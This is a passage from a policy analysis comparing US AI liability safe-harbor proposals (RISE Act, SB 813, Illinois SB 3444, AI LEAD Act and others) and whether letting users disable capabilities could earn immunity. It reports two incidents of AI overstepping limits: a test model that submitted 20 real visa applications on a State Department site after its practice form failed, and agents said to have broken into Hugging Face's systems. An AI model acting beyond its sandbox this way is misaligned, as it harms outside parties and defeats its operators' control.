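|---|---|---|
| The clinic never noticed the switch | Little protection | None if the model is defective |
| The hospital knew the risks and left dosing advice on | Probably protected on design, but not on warnings | None if the model is defective |
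| Ordinary fine-tuning revived dosing advice | A jury would probably decide | Liable if the weak switch made the model defective, perhaps jointly with the fine-tuner |
| The hospital deliberately retrained a model that lacked the capability | Probably protected on design, but not on warnings | Protected if the developer shows that the retraining caused the defect |

In New York, the protection can be more generous than the Kamp-Geer rule, since a developer that wins owes the patient nothing, not even a refund. But to win, the developer must present evidence in court about what the deployer knew and how well the switch worked. The protection would mainly benefit developers that sell to informed institutions and those that remove a capability so thoroughly that only deliberate retraining restores it. A statute that gave immunity to any developer with a switch would therefore matter most where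 the deployer did not know about the switch or the switch did not last, which is where immunity is hardest to justify.

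## What current AI bills offer developers, and what they ask in return

No current bill appears to require developers to let users disable capabilities. The proposals that offer protection from liability require developers to publish documents, obtain a certificate from a private body or report incidents. Other bills would increase developers' liability, which would make a safe harbor worth having. Federal bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

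### Immunity for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), in June 2025. It concerns errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer is immune from civil claims over these errors if, before deployment, it:

- publishes a model card covering training data sources, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards;
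- publishes the model specification, broadly the instructions that set the model's default behavior;
- gives professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, ways of failing and suitable uses.

The bill would let the developer redact trade secrets from the specification, but only if the secrets are unrelated to safety and the developer explains each redaction in writing. The developer would get no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill would override state tort law, except for claims about fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or use outside professional work. An injured client could still sue the professional.

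According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about who pays for errors slows the adoption of useful tools, and professionals already have a duty to understand the tools they use, which they cannot do without information. Many professionals also carry malpractice insurance, so restricting the bill to them gives an injured patient a better chance of being paid than a rule that shifts liability to any deployer.

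But the bill protects a developer that was merely careless. The model card has to be only as rigorous as those of the developer's competitors, so poor testing of dosing advice is enough if the whole industry tests it poorly. The rule on updates is also lenient. If a developer discovers on 1 March that its model doubles the dose for patients with failing kidneys, it has 30 days to update its documents. A patient injured on 15 March could sue the developer only by proving something like recklessness, while a patient injured in April could sue if the developer still hadn't made the update and that led to the injury.

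The clinic would at least learn from good documentation that its model gives dosing advice. It would still need a way to turn that advice off, which the bill does not require. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law by its planned start date of 1 December 2025.

### Protection for private certification

California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have let the state designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given developers broad protection from claims for personal injury and property damage. The main objection was that this protection would remove the strongest financial reason to make a model safe before release, so safety would depend largely on how strict the certifiers were. The bill appears not to have become law before the two-year legislative session ended in November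 2026.

Dean Ball's policy paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar plan with narrower liability protection. Developers could choose to join, and those that a private body found to meet a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply, so state attorneys general could still sue over deceptive safety claims.

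Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He wants the government to authorise several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball recognises that this could cause a "race to the bottom", since developers would like to hire the most lenient certifier, and he relies on government oversight and other safeguards to prevent it. Whether these would work depends largely on whether the government is willing to withdraw a certifier's authority when the certifier's biggest customers would object.

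He would also certify companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models' weights almost weekly. That works for judging how careful a company is in general, but it is poorly suited to a promise that a particular capability is off. A certifier could approve a company's testing procedures in January without knowing whether the dosing switch still worked after an update in June.

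Open-weight models are a problem for any such plan. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a certifier might require, but acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often cannot do it and that people who hold the weights can often remove other safeguards cheaply. A certifier might instead accept proof that the developer had left a dangerous capability out of the weights, since downloaders could not simply switch that safeguard off.

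### The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) covers only "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations or more than $100 million of computing.

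A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it:

- did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a transparency report summarising its risk assessments when it released the model.

The protocol must give a "high-level summary" of matters such as the developer's tests, precautions and danger thresholds, which the developer sets itself. The developer must say "whether and how" it will use outside testers, so it could comply by saying it will use none. It may redact trade secrets and proprietary information, with no exception like the RISE Act's for secrets that bear on safety. The condition that the developer follow the protocol also ends at release, although people can misuse a model for years afterwards.

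A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. These options suggest the best argument for the bill, that a developer could prepare one set of safety documents for several governments instead of a different set for each state. The federal option would also let expert evaluators look for dangers that a website summary leaves out.

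The bill's minimum harm threshold has a strange effect. If a developer was careless but not reckless and its model helped someone injure 99 people with a biological weapon, ordinary tort law would apply, but with 100 people injured, the developer could be immune. Larger disasters give more reason to worry that one claim could bankrupt a company, but they are also when victims most need someone able to pay.

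Critics focused on how little the bill asks of developers. Fortune (2026) quotes experts who thought the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass, and reports that Anthropic compared it to a get-out-of-jail-free card. A rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, would have required reports of catastrophic risks and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), another critic, Scott Wisor, cites a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question was about an exemption in general, so the result doesn't show what people would think of one with stricter conditions.

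The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026).

### Leniency for reporting incidents

The Trump administration's offer came after several alarming incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them.

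After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force sent developers a warning in October that called incident reporting a national security obligation, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Emil Michael, a senior defense official, took charge of designing a reporting process.

On 12 November the task force changed its approach: at a closed White House meeting, its officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months or longer. This account comes from an anonymous official in a Chinese-language news report, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The task force reasoned that the old enforcement triggers might be out of date and were discouraging companies from sharing important information. The administration does not appear to have published a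 document setting out the offer, so it is unclear what a report would have to contain or which agencies have agreed.

The offer seems to cover only penalties from regulators. An agency can decide not to penalise a developer, but it cannot cancel a lawsuit brought by an injured person or a state attorney general. Still, the offer reverses the reliance on existing liability law that Eastland described in October. The Federal Trade Commission had also signalled that it might take AI companies to court over product safety, and that threat would make leniency valuable to them.

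US aviation has long had a bargain of this kind. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The offer excludes crimes and accidents, and an injured passenger can still sue. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for AI from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It considers when to make reporting mandatory, how to collect near-miss reports, and how a system changes if an agency without regulatory powers runs it.

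Near misses are especially relevant to disabled capabilities. If a developer finds that fine-tuning a model on ordinary letters restores disabled dosing advice, a rule that covers only injuries would not require a report, because nobody has been hurt yet. Existing rules have gaps even for much more dramatic events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation.

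### The clinic and the downloader under each offer

The clinic's patient and the downloader's victims would fare very differently under the five offers. In the table, "yes" means that the offer would not block a claim, but the claimant would still have to win under ordinary law.

| Offer | Could the clinic's patient sue the developer? | Could the downloader's victims sue the developer? |
|---|---|---|
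| RISE Act | Only over recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud, if the nurse counts as a learned professional | Yes |
| California's SB 813 | Not if the model has a certificate | Not if the model has a certificate |
| Ball's framework | Probably, because the nurse did not misuse the model | Not if the developer has a certificate |
| Illinois' SB 3444 | Yes, because only one person is hurt | If he kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, only if the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |
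| The administration's leniency | Yes | Yes |

The RISE Act comes closest to the strongest case for holding deployers responsible, because a professional chooses the tool and has a duty to use it properly. Ball's framework mainly protects developers from liability for misuse. Letting users disable capabilities doesn't help when the user is the one misusing the model, so the framework has to be justified by the certifier's work before release.

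### Bills that would increase liability

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*, in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect, whether the product was used normally or misused in a foreseeable way.

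The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it would avoid the economic loss rule that now protects software makers. The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue. It is unclear whether a company could sue, because the bill defines claimants to include corporations but does not list them among those who may bring a case.

A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case as long as the developer was present and able to pay. This is almost the reverse of the Kamp-Geer rule. The clinic that never noticed its dosing switch could probably be dismissed, though the patient might still sue it for malpractice under state law.

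Several provisions would affect a disabling condition directly:

- A change that "solely reduces or mitigates" a risk is not a substantial modification. A clinic could turn off dosing advice without becoming liable as a developer. A vendor whose own unlearning created a new risk might not be so safe.
- For a claim about design, the claimant must normally show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative. A removable module might be one, once a developer has shown that it works in a commercial product.
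- Developers may not use contracts that unreasonably limit their liability. A licence offering a switch and a refund in place of damages would probably be unenforceable, so Congress would have to write the safe harbor into the statute.

The sponsors argue that unpredictable liability endangers the public and small businesses, and that clear product rules would give developers certainty. The bill would provide only some of that certainty, because states could still adopt stronger protections. Its broad definition of harm also renews the worry that one widely used product could lead to ruinous claims.

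More recent federal proposals focus on AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a draft in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would therefore help people who would receive nothing under a refund-only rule.

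A third effort could raise or lower the baseline. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a duty for developers to design their most advanced products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. The draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether injured people could enforce the new duty or would lose claims they have now.

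The Future of Life Institute offers states two model bills, and no state appears to have enacted either. Its Frontier AI Product Liability Act would let a victim collect full compensation from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct helped cause the harm. The institute argues that developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that make a model safe, yet use contracts to pass liability to companies that can hardly test the model. The bill would void any contract that made another company in the chain cover the developer's liability, but a developer could still agree to cover its customers' liability.

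Under the same bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether the model gave someone a genuine ability to understand, direct and override it in time to prevent the harm. In the clinic's case, the court would ask whether staff knew that the model gave dosing advice, whether anyone had the authority to turn it off, and whether they could practically do so during a normal working day.

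Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years. If relevant records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. These records would be useful in a dispute over why a disabled capability came back.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers pay for harm that reaches 100 deaths or about $1 billion in property damage, however careful they had been. The Illinois bill would remove liability at those same thresholds. The Act's justification is that even reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger of frontier models, as with other activities the law calls abnormally dangerous. It would exempt deployers from claims under the Act but leave their other liabilities in place.

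For an open-weight model, the developer would owe compensation for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by modified copies. Letting downloaders switch off capabilities would be no defence. Deleting a virology module before release would help the developer only by making a catastrophe less likely. Critics of strict liability would reply that a company may not be able to pay for such a catastrophe, and that five years of liability for what strangers do with a model could end open releases of the most capable models. Supporters could answer that those releases should end, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released.

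### How a disabling condition compares

A good safe harbor condition should reduce harm, protect third parties, be verifiable and be hard to satisfy with a token gesture. The table compares the conditions in current proposals with a requirement that developers let users disable model capabilities.

| Condition | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it reduce harm? | Does it protect third parties? | Would a token gesture be enough? |
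|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents (RISE Act) | That they exist, but not that they are accurate | If professionals act on them | Partly, since they can sue the professional | Often |
| Published safety plan (SB 3444) | Only in part | If the developer's plan is good | Not in the largest disasters | Yes |
| Private certificate (SB 813, Ball) | Yes, though its quality is harder to judge | If certifiers are strict | Only by preventing harm | If certifiers are lenient |
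| Incident reports (the administration) | Not what goes unreported | After something has gone wrong | Yes, they keep their claims | Possibly |
| Switch for a capability | Yes for the switch, with difficulty for the capability | If the capability is actually off | Not if the developer is immune to their claims | Unless the law sets a test |

A disabling condition is easier to verify than it first appears, because an independent laboratory can use a restoration test to check the claim it makes about a product. A published safety plan mostly describes a company's internal conduct. To check incident reports, outsiders have to discover incidents that a company may prefer to hide. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators.

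A working switch reduces harm more directly than a document does, because it stops the model from giving dosing advice instead of only warning people about it. Certification could do more than either, because a certifier can require a developer to fix a danger for every customer before release. But a certifier that looks only at procedures could miss a capability that one test of the model would reveal.

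Pairing a disabling condition with full immunity has its worst effects on third parties. Under the RISE Act, an injured patient can still sue a licensed professional, and the administration's offer does not affect private claims. Under a refund-only rule, the same patient might be able to sue only a clinic that cannot pay. This problem comes from the scope of the immunity rather than the disabling condition, since a legislature could require the same switch in return for immunity that covers only deployers' losses.

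A token switch, such as one that lets users disable only poetry, is at least as easy to imagine as a token document. Developers could also make a document less useful by listing every conceivable failure, so that no particular warning stands out. The law can address token switches by naming the capabilities that matter, requiring them to be off by default, and setting a test for whether disabled capabilities can be restored, though each rule adds cost.

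The Future of Life Institute's approach to control lets a court judge whether a switch for disabling a capability was useful in practice, instead of setting fixed tests. A token switch would therefore give a developer almost no legal protection. The approach also gives developers much less certainty, since they would learn whether their switch was good enough only after someone had been hurt.

A condition for immunity also achieves more if it requires something the law does not already require. New York will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, and California already does. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would require transparency and incident reports from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. As such duties spread, immunity in exchange for publishing documents increasingly rewards developers for what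 they must do anyway. No law yet requires developers to make capabilities removable, so a safe harbor might still persuade them to do so.
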